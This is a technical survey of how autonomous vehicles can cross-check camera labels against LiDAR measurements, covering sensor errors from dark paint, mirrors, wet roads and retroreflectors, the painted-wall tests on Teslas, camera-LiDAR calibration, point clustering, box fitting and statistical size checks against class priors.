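For their simulations, Muckenhuber and colleagues divided road-scene materials into 7 classes and 23 subclasses instead of trying to work out reflectance from colour. They measured nine of the subclasses with an infrared camera at 945 nanometres, tilting the camera to record how reflectance changed with angle.

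Chemists are trying to make dark paint easier for LiDAR to detect. *Synthesis of LiDAR-Detectable True Black Core/Shell Nanomaterial* presents a black pigment designed for this. *Dual‐Function Ceramic Pigments for Energy‐Efficient and Secure Autonomous Vehicles* reports that LiDAR detects commercial car pigments inconsistently as conditions change, and offers an alternative that scatters more near-infrared light. Developers of a new pigment have a reason to stress the faults of old ones, but the vanishing black car is evidence for their claim. The Hyundai result doesn't contradict it, since that result comes from dry conditions and moderate distances.

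Missing points are hard to interpret in a cross-check because software cannot tell from a camera image whether to expect them. If the camera detects a dark van and the LiDAR returns nothing from that direction, the van may not exist, or it may absorb infrared light. If the LiDAR instead returns a dense set of points from flat road there, the evidence against the van is much stronger.

### Errors that depend on brightness

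A LiDAR sensor registers an echo when its voltage crosses a threshold. A strong echo crosses it sooner than a weak one, even if both reach the sensor at the same time, which causes an error called range walk. If a pulse takes 3 nanoseconds to rise to its peak, the uncorrected difference in measured distance between a very bright surface and a barely detectable one could approach 45 centimetres, enough to matter when measuring the size of a car.

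Sensors can remove most of this error because they also measure the strength of the echo. *Spline Sketches* (2022) explains the method for sensors that count single photons. Such a detector has to recover after each photon, so the recorded echo from a bright surface bunches towards its leading edge. The sensor corrects for this using a table that links measured brightness to timing error. This technique is well established, but it works only until the detector saturates, after which brighter surfaces no longer produce higher values.

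The errors left in finished sensors are small. *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) describes a test of eight target colours about 2.5 metres from the sensor. The average measured distances for white, red, green, blue, cyan, yellow and purple were within 4 millimetres of one another. Black was measured at 2,437.9 millimetres, 22.8 millimetres nearer than red, the farthest colour. Uncorrected range walk would make a black surface seem farther away, not nearer, so the sensor's built-in correction may overshoot for very dark surfaces.

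The angle of the surface can add a larger error. For *Self-Supervised Depth Correction of Lidar Measurements from Map Consistency Loss* (2023), researchers used a theodolite, a surveyor's instrument, to measure the true position of a board in front of an Ouster OS0-128. One side of the board was white and the other had black markers. The LiDAR's error reached 10 centimetres when the beam met the board at about 80°, and was larger for the side with black markers. The angle made no difference when the white side was 5.3 metres away.

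Most of these errors shift a surface without changing its width or height. If one panel is all black, its points move together. A black-and-white pattern on a flat board could produce a false relief, about 2 centimetres deep if the error were the same as in the colour test. A flat picture of a car on the road surface would need about 1.5 metres of false relief to match a real car's height.

### Glass, mirrors, wet roads and reflectors

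The relation between power and distance assumes a matt surface. A mirror instead reflects the beam in a single direction. If the beam hits another object, some light can return to the sensor via the mirror. The sensor cannot detect the change in direction, so it places the point along the beam's original direction, at the full length of the path. With a mirror 10 metres away and a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the point appears 15 metres from the sensor, behind the mirror. An attacker can use mirrors to create such points.

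Water can have the same effect. The radiometric review shows a scan in which laser light reflected off water onto a cliff and back, producing points below the water's surface. These false points were dimmer than the real ones, so software can use brightness to help filter them out. On a wet road, the reflection of the car ahead can appear as points below the asphalt. The road may also disappear from the scan, because smooth water reflects most of the light away from the scanner.

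Even a dry road is hard to measure from far away. A beam from a sensor 2 metres above the ground meets the road 50 metres ahead at an angle of incidence of almost 88°, and the asphalt returns only 4% of the power it would if it faced the sensor. At 10 metres it returns about 20%. The painted illusions that Shuvo and Hossain simulated took effect within 6 to 10 metres, where a dry road should still return plenty of points.

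Glass lets most of a LiDAR's light through, so the sensor may record points from a car's seats instead of its windows, or from something on the far side of the car, and it can miss a glass door altogether. The roof, pillars and painted panels usually still outline the car, but software that measures it must not count points seen through the windows as part of its body.

Retroreflectors, such as traffic signs and number plates, send light back towards its source. Muckenhuber and colleagues express reflectance relative to a perfect matt surface, and on that scale a retroreflector can exceed 100%. When a retroreflector is close to the scanner, its echo can be strong enough to saturate the detector and cut off the top of the recorded pulse, which often makes the object seem nearer than it is.

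Farther away, a retroreflector can seem too large. The beam widens with distance and has soft edges, so a pulse aimed just beside a sign may still touch it. An ordinary board would reflect too little of this edge light to register, but a retroreflector can return enough to create a point beside the sign. This effect, called blooming, is an exception to the rule that a surface coating cannot add to an object's measured size. At 100 metres the beam is about 10 centimetres wide, so blooming could add several centimetres to each side of a sign, and possibly more if the reflector is very bright, an error that matters for a sign but much less for a car.

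### The painted-wall test

On 15 March 2025, Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, published a demonstration in which he set up a styrofoam wall across a road and covered it with an image of the road and landscape behind it. He drove a Tesla Model Y towards it in daylight, reached 40 miles per hour and switched on Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system. The car went through the wall. A prototype based on a Lexus RX, with LiDAR from the American company Luminar, stopped in front of it.

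Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* reported Rober's explanation that a LiDAR car "detects a wall without seeing the image at all". This is physically sound, because a large foam panel facing the car is easy for LiDAR to detect whatever picture is on it. A wall 50 metres away would receive about 16 points per square metre, even at the coarser point spacing used in the earlier examples.

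The wall was the last of six tests, and the other five used a child-sized mannequin. *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test* (Glon, 2025) reports that the Tesla stopped when the mannequin stood in the road and when it ran out, but failed to detect it in fog and rain. The Lexus stopped each time. Electrek's *Everyone's missing the point of the Tesla Vision vs. LiDAR* adds that the Tesla also did well against bright lights, and that the fog and rain were far heavier than drivers usually meet. It describes the wall test as entertainment and the other five as useful. The wall test has little value as a simulation of everyday driving, but it separates appearance from shape better than the others.

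The video started several disputes, including one about the software. Its title asked whether one could fool a "self driving car", but Rober had used Autopilot, not Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. His opening line did mention Autopilot. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) also listed potential problems with the video, including that it used several takes and that Autopilot appeared to be off in parts of the footage.

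Critics noticed that Autopilot had switched off just before the crash. Tangermann, in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*, reports that Rober released raw footage, said that Autopilot disengaged 17 frames before impact, and denied touching the pedals. According to Electrek, Autopilot normally turns itself off about a second before an unavoidable collision. If the camera recorded 30 frames a second, the car travelled about 10 metres in those 17 frames, which lasted a little over half a second. Even with hard braking, a car going 40 miles per hour needs about 20 metres to stop, so it was too late to avoid the wall.

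The YouTuber Kevin Paffrath alleged that Luminar had paid Rober. Rober's description of the video said that Luminar had provided the car but had not paid him. Transport Topics' *Luminar Stock Jumps as Viral Video Backs Its Tech Over Tesla* reported that the company shared the video on social media and that its shares rose 27% on 17 March. Luminar had an interest in how the car it lent performed, which is a reason to want an independent repeat, especially of the fog and rain tests, where the set-up could easily favour one vehicle.

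Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner, soon repeated the wall test with FSD switched on. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, describes several runs in a Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2. The car failed to detect the wall each time, and Paul had to brake. Carscoops reports that it did register something when it was inches away, which Rober thought might have been due to its parking sensors. Paul then switched to a Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and FSD 13. It displayed the obstacle early and stopped by itself on every run.

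The Model Y's failure is evidence against the objection that Rober's result came only from using Autopilot. The Cybertruck's success shows that a system without LiDAR can detect a painted wall, at least in some conditions. A moving camera can pick up clues that a still image lacks: the edges of the panel stand out against the landscape, and the painted road does not shift as a real road would when the car approaches.

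Paul's test does not show which of Tesla's changes made the difference. The Cybertruck had better cameras, a newer computer and newer software, and MotorBiscuit says the Cybertruck's runs took place in the evening. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* reports that some viewers thought the light could have affected the result. A fair comparison would change one of these at a time and repeat the runs with several pictures. Both software versions are now old, so neither result describes a current Tesla.

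A single staged crash proves that a failure can happen, but it is not enough to estimate how often. Rober compared two complete vehicles, each with its own braking software, so the sensors were not the only difference. The wall also tested the simplest use of LiDAR, since a car can stop for a large surface across its lane without identifying it.

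## Measuring the object the camera has named

To check a label, a car's software has to find the laser points on the labelled object and work out its size. The detector supplies a rectangle in pixels, while the LiDAR supplies positions in metres, measured from a different place on the vehicle. The software projects the points into the image, keeps those that fall inside the rectangle, discards any that belong to the road or the background, and fits a box to the rest.

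### Projecting points into the image

To find the pixel that matches a LiDAR point, the software converts the point's position to coordinates measured from the camera and then applies the pinhole relation. Kozonek, Zeller and colleagues, in *On the Fusion of Camera and Lidar for 3D Object Detection*, combine the two steps in an equation of this form:

Z (u, v, 1)ᵀ = K [R t] (x, y, z, 1)ᵀ

The point is at (x, y, z) in LiDAR coordinates, and (u, v) is its pixel. The matrix R rotates the LiDAR's axes to match the camera's, and t is the shift between the two sensors. The matrix K contains the focal length f in pixels and the pixel (a, b) at the centre of the view. Z is the point's distance in front of the camera. If X and Y are its distances to the right of the camera and below it, the equation comes down to

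u = a + fX/Z and v = b + fY/Z

The return in the earlier example was 49.96 metres ahead of the LiDAR, 1.74 metres to its left and 0.87 metres below it. If the camera faces the same way and sits half a metre in front of the LiDAR and 30 centimetres lower, the point is 49.46 metres ahead of the camera, 1.74 metres to its left and 0.57 metres below it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image centre at (960, 540), the point appears at pixel (925, 552).

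Engineers find K, R and t by calibration. Kozonek and colleagues photographed a checkerboard several times to obtain K and to correct for the way the lens bends straight lines. They then placed a checkerboard where both sensors could detect it, marked its four corners by hand in the image and in the point cloud, and computed the rotation R and shift t that best map one set of corners onto the other.

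Some newer methods need no checkerboard. *Generalizable Target-Less Joint Intrinsic-Extrinsic Camera-LiDAR Calibration using Deep Pixel-Point Correspondences* (2026) matches pixels directly with LiDAR points. On KITTI, a standard collection of driving recordings, its errors were 2.25 centimetres and 0.05° when K was known, compared with 2.92 centimetres and 0.14° for an earlier method. Quick calibration from a single shot of a target can be much less accurate. *Can a Display Be Used for Rapid LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration?* (2026) reports average rotation errors of 0.38° and 1.46° for this approach on two real devices.

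LiDAR points can closely match the pixels and still be in the wrong places. *Agreement Is Not Accuracy* (2026) investigates errors in the vertical angles of a LiDAR's beams, which can stay hidden because the calibration adjusts R and t to compensate. If the angle between the beams at the top and bottom of a car is wrong by 0.1°, the car's measured height at 50 metres is wrong by about 9 centimetres.

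### Selecting the points in the box

The edges of an image box correspond to a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance. *Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2017) calls the part of this pyramid within the sensor's range a frustum. To select the points in the frustum, the software only has to keep every point that projects inside the box.

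The frustum contains everything in that direction, near or far. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, the frustum for a pedestrian also includes points from bicycles in front of the person and a building behind.

Image boxes also tend to be larger than the objects in them. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers 36 by 30 pixels at 50 metres. If the box extends 5 pixels too far on every side, 41% of its area is not car. In *LCF3D*, Sgaravatti, Pieroni and colleagues (2026) deliberately enlarge the box slightly, which makes it less likely to cut off part of the object but includes more background.

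They can also replace the box with a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. Masarykova, Fech and colleagues also use masks in *Effect of Post-Processing Methods on CPU-based 3D Object Detection*, and shrink them slightly before measuring height because the pixels near the edge are unreliable.

Even a perfect mask would include some background points. A LiDAR on the roof can detect part of a wall over the top of a car, while the car hides that part from a lower camera. When the software projects the wall points into the image, they land on the car.

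### Removing the road and the background

A simple way to find the road is to fit a plane to it. The program picks three points at random, counts how many others lie within, say, 20 centimetres of the plane through them, and repeats this many times. It keeps the plane with the most nearby points and removes those points.

Roads are rarely that flat. If the road rises 2% more steeply than the plane, its surface is 40 centimetres above the plane after 20 metres, and the program treats it as an obstacle. If the road falls below the plane instead, the program can remove the bottom 40 centimetres of a car along with the road.

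Rieken and Maurer (2020), in *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving*, therefore model the ground as a grid of heights instead of a single plane. Their program first picks out likely road points by the slope between neighbouring points, then stores ground heights in the grid. It smooths these heights, fills empty cells from the cells around them, and compares every point with the ground height in its cell. It can also store several height ranges at the same place, which keeps a car separate from the branches above it.

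After removing the road, the software still has to separate the object from whatever is in front of it or behind it. Kozonek and colleagues sort the points in the image box into three groups by distance from the camera, one each for the foreground, the object and the background. They assume the object fills most of the box, so they keep the largest group. They ignore sideways position so that a truck stays in one group even when a tree trunk in front of it splits the truck's points into two patches.

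This shortcut can cause errors in a size check, because the program divides any set of points into three groups, even if there is no object. If the frustum contains only flat road with a car painted on it, the largest group is a strip of asphalt. Removing the road points first avoids this error.

A more flexible method joins neighbouring points into clusters if the gap between them is small enough. The permissible gap has to grow with distance. Rieken and Maurer use a threshold that, for points at range r and a horizontal spacing of Δθ, is

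s = s₀ + r sin Δθ / sin(β − Δθ)

The constant s₀ allows for noise, and β is the shallowest angle between the beam and a surface at which the program should join neighbouring points. If β is 10° and the columns are 0.2° apart, the second term is about 20 centimetres at 10 metres and 1 metre at 50 metres. A smaller threshold would break the side of a car into pieces when the sensor is nearly in line with it, but a threshold of 1 metre can join a pedestrian to a van half a metre behind. Rieken and Maurer reduce such mistakes by also requiring the two points' height ranges to overlap or nearly overlap.

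Thin objects are also hard to measure. Masarykova and colleagues found that laser light often passes through the frame and wheels of a bicycle and returns from a wall behind it. They therefore sort the bicycle's points by distance and discard those much farther away than the nearest 60%.

### Fitting a box

The software now has a cluster of points that should all lie on one object. Traffic objects mostly stand upright, so the software can treat height separately and view the points from above. Ding, Ming and Wang (2023), in *An Efficient Convex Hull-Based Vehicle Pose Estimation Method for 3D LiDAR*, take the height as the difference between the highest and lowest points. They then reduce the view from above to its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the points.

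Next, the program tries a rectangle around this outline at every heading from 0° to 90° in half-degree steps, and must then choose one. *Towards Multi-Object Detection and Tracking in Urban Scenario under Uncertainties* (2018) starts with the smallest-area rectangle. This can give the wrong heading when the points form an L, as they do when the sensor detects the rear and one side of a car. For cars, the method therefore fits lines to the two arms of the L. Ding and colleagues instead minimise the area between the rectangle's visible sides and the points, because a box that covers this area would block road that is free.

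On 26,824 vehicles from KITTI, their method had an average heading error of 1.7°, compared with 3.4° and 3.8° for two older methods. They used hand-labelled boxes to select each vehicle's points, so these figures exclude errors from removing the road and separating objects. In their own recordings from an industrial park, many errors were close to 4° because wing mirrors stuck out of the outline and turned the rectangle.

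An error in heading also changes the measured size. If the rectangle is off by an angle δ, the width of a box that encloses a car of length L and width W is up to

W cos δ + L sin δ

For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, an error of 4° can increase the measured width to 2.11 metres. At the average error of 1.7°, the increase is at most 13 centimetres.

### The far side is missing

The largest error comes from parts of the object that are missing from the scan. *Behind the Curtain* (Xu, Zhong and Neumann, 2021) lists three causes: another object is in the way, the surface returns too little light, or the object hides its own far side. The last happens to every object in every scan, which is why Xu and colleagues call LiDAR data "2.5D".

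Suppose a car with a flat rear is straight ahead at 50 metres. A sensor with points 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically may record four rows of ten points, all on the rear face. The table compares the car's actual size with the sizes of a box around those points and a box that also contains one stray point from a wall 6 metres beyond the rear face.

| Dimension | Actual car | Points on the rear face | With one stray point |
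|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.5 m | about 0.2 m | about 6 m |
| Width | 1.8 m | 1.57 m | 1.57 m |
| Height | 1.5 m | 1.05 m | 1.05 m |

The 20 centimetres of length in the third column come from noise in the range measurements. A sloping rear window would add some real depth, but most of the car's length would still be missing. The stray point makes the car seem longer than it is. If the wall were 4.5 metres beyond the rear face, the measured length would be exactly right by accident. A flat panel in front of the same wall would then seem as long as a car.

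Software can narrow the width and height more than the table suggests. The beams just outside the car's edges return from something farther away, so the car cannot extend as far as the next column or row. If n columns spaced g apart hit the car, its width is between (n − 1)g and (n + 1)g. Ten columns 17.5 centimetres apart give a width between 1.57 and 1.92 metres, and four rows give a height between 1.05 and 1.75 metres. This reasoning fails if the edges of the car are too dark to return light. It also gives no upper limit for the length, because no beam reaches the space behind the car.

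A car stands on the road, which gives another useful limit on its height. Rieken and Maurer measure height from the ground below the object instead of from the lowest point on it. In this example, the top row of points is at most 35 centimetres below the car's roof, so the height measured from the road would be between 1.15 and 1.5 metres. That height would also include the part of the car that the software removed along with the road.

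A measured length of 20 centimetres may be only a minimum, and software needs to record when it is. Rieken and Maurer label a dimension as bounded if the sensor detected both of its ends, and as an open interval if it detected only one end or neither. Their program checks whether something nearer to the sensor adjoins the object's apparent edge. If a van covers the left part of a car, the car's visible width is only a minimum. The length of a car seen from straight behind should also count as a minimum, because the sensor can't detect the car's front end.

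The orientation can be wrong too. A common rule assumes that a car travels parallel to its longest visible side, but when the car is seen from behind, that side is the rear bumper. The program may then turn the box by 90° and record the car's width as its length. Rieken and Maurer keep both interpretations until the object's motion shows which is right.

The view improves as the vehicles move. If the car is in the next lane, with its near side 2.6 metres to the left or right of the sensor, that side spans 0.25° at 50 metres and gets one or two columns of points. At 10 metres it spans 4.4° and gets 22 columns, enough to measure the full length. A program that follows the car from scan to scan can keep the longest reliable measurement, but that measurement may not be available when the driver or the automated system has to decide whether to brake.

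Many 3D detectors estimate the hidden part instead. Qi and colleagues trained a network to predict a box around the whole object even when most of it is hidden. But their network can take the camera's class as an input, and it chooses from a set of standard sizes before making small adjustments. If the camera labels a flat panel as a car, the network may return a car-sized box, and comparing that box with the usual size of a car would not test the label. Masarykova and colleagues suggest using typical dimensions for each class to correct boxes that are too narrow, which would cause the same problem. A size check has to use the measured points before any such correction.

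### Misalignment, delay and loose boxes

Engineers usually calibrate the sensors once, before the vehicle goes into use. Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, point out that vibration, changes of temperature and loose tolerances in the mountings then shift them. *MambaFusion* (2026) gives 0.5° as a realistic amount of drift in the field. Even a much smaller rotation matters at a distance. For a misalignment of 0.2° at 50 metres, the sideways error is

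50 m × tan 0.2° ≈ 0.17 m

or about one column of points on the sensor in the example. At 0.5° it is 44 centimetres, nearly the width of a pedestrian.

Software can monitor the alignment while the vehicle is driving. In *Cal or No Cal?* (2025), Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues trained a network to decide whether an image and a point cloud match. On KITTI, it correctly classified about 99% of cases with misalignments between 0.5° and 1°, and it raised no false alarms. But they trained it to accept rotations of up to 0.3° as normal, so it would probably not report the 17-centimetre error above.

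Correcting the drift is harder than detecting it. Ma and Yan tested a program that matches edges in the image to jumps in LiDAR distance, using 27 recordings from Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. When they introduced a mild misalignment averaging 1.25°, the program's correction increased it to 6.24°. Combining 20 scans reduced large rotation errors by 2.5° but increased the error in the camera's estimated position by 18 centimetres. They suggest that leaves, road texture and shadows create too many edges unrelated to depth. Painted edges are also unrelated to depth, so an attacker's pattern might disrupt this correction as well as the detector.

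A delay between the two sensors has much the same effect as a misalignment. The delay in Argoverse 2 is about 10 milliseconds, during which a car crossing the road at 15 metres per second moves 15 centimetres. If the vehicle carrying the sensors is turning at 20° per second, it rotates by 0.2° in that time. Software can correct for that vehicle's motion, which is measured continuously, but it has to estimate the other car's motion from earlier scans. Rieken and Maurer keep the exact time of every point for this purpose.

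The next table gives the size of these errors for the rear of the car at 50 metres.

| Source of error | Assumed amount | Effect at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment after good calibration | 0.05° | 4 cm sideways |
| Small misalignment | 0.2° | 17 cm sideways |
| Drift in the field | 0.5° | 44 cm sideways |
| Delay, with a car crossing at 15 m/s | 10 ms | 15 cm sideways |
| Loose image box | 5 pixels | 25 cm extra on each side |
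| Wrong heading | 4° | up to 31 cm added to the width |
| Gaps between columns | 0.2° | 5 or 23 cm lost from the width |
| Gaps between rows | 0.4° | 10 or 45 cm lost from the height |

Misalignment and delay move the image box relative to the points, but they do not stretch the object. If the software measures only the points inside the box, a shift of 17 centimetres can cut a column of points off one side of the car and include a column of background points on the other. The software can avoid most of this error by first grouping the points into clusters, one per object. It then uses the box only to choose a cluster, and measures the whole cluster, including any points outside the box. This works as long as most of the right object is still inside the box, which is likely for a car but doubtful for a distant pedestrian after half a degree of drift.

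### Height from a single range

At long range, too few laser points may land on an object to fit a box. For this reason, Kozonek and colleagues' program could not locate some distant cars that the camera had detected. Sgaravatti and colleagues discard any frustum with fewer than ten points. With the spacing used above, a pedestrian returns fewer than ten points beyond about 60 metres, and the rear of a car does so beyond about 105 metres.

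The camera can help here, because its pixels are closer together than the laser points. A single LiDAR return supplies the distance Z in the pinhole relation h = fH/Z, which leaves the object's height as

H = hZ/f

An object's real height can be calculated from its apparent height in the camera image and its distance measured by LiDAR. This distinguishes a real car 30 metres away from a model 3 metres away that looks the same to the camera. The same calculation works for width but not for length.

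Nearly all the error in this method comes from the image. At 50 metres, a 5-centimetre error in range changes the calculated height of a car by less than 2 millimetres, while each pixel of error in the box changes it by 5 centimetres. At 100 metres, each pixel of error changes the height by 10 centimetres, which is still much less than the 70 centimetres between rows of laser points at that distance.

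Masarykova and colleagues calculate height this way, from the mask's height and the average distance of the points inside it. They then move the box so that its base is level with the lowest point. Together with their other corrections, this increased the average overlap between their car boxes and hand-labelled ones by 5.6 percentage points on recordings from Delft.

The shortcut takes h from the picture, which is a serious weakness against appearance attacks. It also assumes that the object is upright and all at about the same distance. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above the road views a painting that imitates an object 1 metre tall and 6 metres away. To look right, the paint has to stretch along the asphalt from 6 to 18 metres ahead. The painting appears 167 pixels tall in the image, and the laser points on it are about 10 metres away on average, so the formula gives a height of 1.67 metres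 for a flat painting. The software should therefore apply the formula only to points that remain after it removes the road, and there are none for this painting.

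## Comparing measured size with the size expected of the class

A size check compares an object's measured dimensions with the class's size prior, the distribution of length, width and height expected of that class. For example, an object 1.75 metres wide is about as wide as a car and more than twice as wide as a pedestrian, so if the detector has labelled it "pedestrian", the label is probably wrong. To automate this check, the software needs figures for how much pedestrians' widths vary and how accurate the measurement is.

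### Where the expected sizes come from

Most size priors come from driving datasets, in which people have drawn a 3D box around each vehicle and person in recorded LiDAR scans. For one such dataset, *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded an 18-kilometre route by day, at dusk and at night, and annotators drew about 1.2 million boxes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, in metres, of the dimensions for five of the dataset's 12 classes.

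| | Car | Van | Truck | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.33 ± 0.79 | 5.45 ± 0.95 | 8.07 ± 3.61 | 1.96 ± 0.42 | 0.75 ± 0.21 |
| Width | 1.88 ± 0.31 | 2.22 ± 0.37 | 3.09 ± 0.87 | 0.88 ± 0.25 | 0.70 ± 0.17 |
| Height | 1.65 ± 0.34 | 2.31 ± 0.44 | 3.45 ± 0.90 | 1.74 ± 0.39 | 1.66 ± 0.25 |
| Number of objects | 8,502 | 640 | 343 | 299 | 758 |

Average sizes in other datasets are similar. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) lists an average car of 4.62 by 1.95 by 1.73 metres and an average pedestrian of 0.73 by 0.67 by 1.77 metres for nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore.

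The spread can differ much more. According to *WeakM3D* (2022), most cars in KITTI are between 1.4 and 1.6 metres high, whereas the range within one standard deviation of the DrivIng average is 1.31 to 1.99 metres. Some of this difference is probably real, since KITTI dates from 2012 and tall cars have become more common, but labelling errors may add to it. *The Interstate-24 3D Dataset* (2023) compares labelled vehicles with their true dimensions and reports errors with a standard deviation of about 34 centimetres in length, 9 in width and 18 in height. People drew those labels on camera images, so the figures may not apply to LiDAR labels. Even if they did, removing the height error would reduce the standard deviation of car heights in DrivIng only from 34 centimetres to 29.

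Moving objects cause another labelling error. A rotating LiDAR can take 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, but annotators place all the boxes as if the sensor had recorded everything at one moment. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that this can put boxes well away from the objects' true positions. This error should affect a size prior less, because a misplaced box can still have the right dimensions.

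Datasets also define classes differently. *MDT3D* (2023) reports that the boxes for cyclists in the ONCE dataset contain only the bicycle, while those in KITTI include the rider. Software that took its expected height from ONCE but measured the bicycle and rider together would find almost every cyclist too tall.

Priors can also come from a language model. *OpenSight* (2023) uses typical sizes from GPT-4, which gave 4.63 by 1.96 by 1.74 metres for a car. Each dimension is within a centimetre of the nuScenes average, and the dimensions it gave for a pedestrian match the nuScenes averages exactly. GPT-4 had probably learned the dataset's statistics, so the close match does not independently confirm them.

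Detectors have long used class averages to estimate the size of objects. The network in *3D Bounding Box Estimation Using Deep Learning and Geometry* (2016) predicts an object's dimensions as differences from the average for its class. A size check uses the same averages to find objects whose size doesn't fit their class.

### Scoring one dimension

Suppose the measured size is s, and the class has mean μ and standard deviation σ_class. If the measurement error has standard deviation σ_meas and does not depend on the object's true size, the two variances add, which gives the score

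z = (s − μ)/√(σ_class² + σ_meas²)

The score is the number of standard deviations between the measurement and the class average.

The spacing of the laser points gives an estimate of σ_meas. An object extends, on average, half a gap beyond its outermost points on each side, so if n columns spaced g apart land on it, the best estimate of its width is ng. The error depends on where the columns happen to fall and has a standard deviation of g/√6. At 50 metres, the sensor in the earlier examples has columns 17.5 centimetres apart, so ten columns give a width of 1.75 metres with an error of about 7 centimetres. For the label "pedestrian", the score is

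z = (1.75 − 0.70)/√(0.17² + 0.07²) ≈ 5.7

and for the label "car" it is −0.4. If sizes follow a normal distribution, a correctly labelled object scores above 3.3 or below −3.3 about once in 1,000 tests. With that threshold the software would reject "pedestrian" and accept "car".

The outcome is less clear for similar classes. At 50 metres, the rows of points are 35 centimetres apart and the error in height is about 14 centimetres. A van of average height, 2.31 metres, scores only 1.8 as a car at that distance, so the software would accept the label "car". With a prior from KITTI, which has a mean of about 1.5 metres and a standard deviation of perhaps 10 centimetres, the same van would score 4.7 and the software would reject the label.

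A narrow prior can make the software reject real vehicles, however. With the KITTI figures, a real off-road car 1.9 metres high scores 2.3 at 50 metres but 3.8 at 10 metres, where the sensor can measure it more accurately. The software would accept the car at a distance and reject it nearby. Developers therefore need a prior that represents the vehicles on the roads where the system will operate.

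The normal distribution also describes some classes poorly. Trucks in the table have an average length of 8.07 metres and a standard deviation of 3.61, so a truck 85 centimetres long would be only two standard deviations below the average. The class includes both rigid and articulated trucks, which have quite different lengths. A histogram of the lengths in the dataset would represent the class better than a single average and standard deviation.

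### Testing three dimensions together

If software tests length, width and height separately and each test wrongly rejects 1 object in 1,000, the three together can wrongly reject almost 3 in 1,000. Separate tests also ignore the fact that long cars tend to be wide. The Mahalanobis distance, d, combines the dimensions into one score and takes such relationships into account:

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

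Here s contains the three measured dimensions and μ contains the class averages. The matrix Σ contains the variance of each dimension and the covariance of each pair, adding variation within the class to measurement error. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, d² is the sum of the three squared z scores. For normally distributed sizes, d² exceeds 16.3 about once in 1,000 tests.

With only length and width, and a correlation of ρ between them, the formula becomes

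d² = (z_L² − 2ρ z_L z_W + z_W²)/(1 − ρ²)

This example uses a correlation ρ of 0.6 between car length and width and ignores measurement error. An object 5.5 metres long and 2.35 metres wide is 1.5 standard deviations above the average car in both dimensions, which gives d² = 2.8. If it is 5.5 metres long but only 1.4 metres wide, its width is 1.5 standard deviations below average and d² rises to 11.3. With two dimensions, only about 1 car in 100 has a d² above 9.2. Separate z tests on length and width would treat these two objects as equally plausible cars.

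The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption. Developers can calculate the real value from the individual boxes in a dataset, but not from a table of means and standard deviations. They also have to allow for correlated measurement errors, such as when a box fitted at the wrong heading is both too long and too wide.

### When part of the object is hidden

In the earlier example of a car seen from straight behind, the laser points spanned only 20 centimetres of its length. If the software treated this as the car's length, the score would be (0.2 − 4.33)/0.79, or −5.2. The software would then reject nearly every car seen from behind.

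Since the 20 centimetres are only a minimum, the software needs a one-sided test, based on the probability that an object of the class is at least as long as the visible part. If that part has length m, and sizes follow a normal distribution, the probability is

p = 1 − Φ((m − μ)/σ)

where σ combines the class and measurement errors as before, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a car with 20 centimetres visible, p is almost 1, so the measurement is no evidence against the label.

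For a "pedestrian" with 1.75 metres of visible width, p is less than 1 in 100 million. Any hidden part could only make the object wider. An object that measures too large is therefore evidence against its label even if part of it is hidden, but one that measures too small is evidence only if the sensor has detected both of its ends. Rieken and Maurer's program, described earlier, records whether both ends were detected for each dimension. A combined test can use the Mahalanobis distance for the fully visible dimensions and the one-sided test for the others.

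Excess size can still have causes other than manipulation. The software may have grouped a pedestrian and a van half a metre behind into one cluster, so it should first try splitting the cluster in two. If the object's heading is uncertain, the software should also try both ways of assigning the horizontal dimensions to length and width, and reject the label only if neither fits.

Incomplete views cause a similar asymmetry when software checks positions. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a monitor that compares the boxes reported for objects with a grid of places where the LiDAR detected surfaces. The monitor can reliably detect a box that is too far from the vehicle, but it may miss one that is too close, because that box may still overlap the object's real edge.

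The one-sided test has to use the visible length. When a side seems too short, Deniz and Koçyiğit usually extend it to the average for the class assigned from the camera image, and a length produced that way would always fit the label.

### Comparing the label with alternatives

A z score measures how poorly an object fits its label, but not whether any other label would fit better. For that, the software can calculate a likelihood ratio:

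Λ = p(s | c)/p(s | k)

The numerator is the probability density of the measured size for the camera's class, c, and the denominator is its density for an alternative class, k. A ratio far below 1 favours the alternative. With the figures above, a width of 1.75 metres is about six million times as likely for a car as for a pedestrian.

No dataset of a few thousand objects can support such an extreme number. The 758 pedestrians in DrivIng give little information about widths that occur less than once in several hundred people, so estimates for those widths depend mostly on assuming a normal distribution. Developers can limit this problem by setting a minimum probability density for every class, so that one odd measurement cannot outweigh all the other evidence.

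Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, use histograms from driving datasets instead of normal distributions. Their program finds the share of each class that falls in the same size interval as the object, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each class:

P(k | s) = p(s | k) P(k)/Σⱼ p(s | j) P(j)

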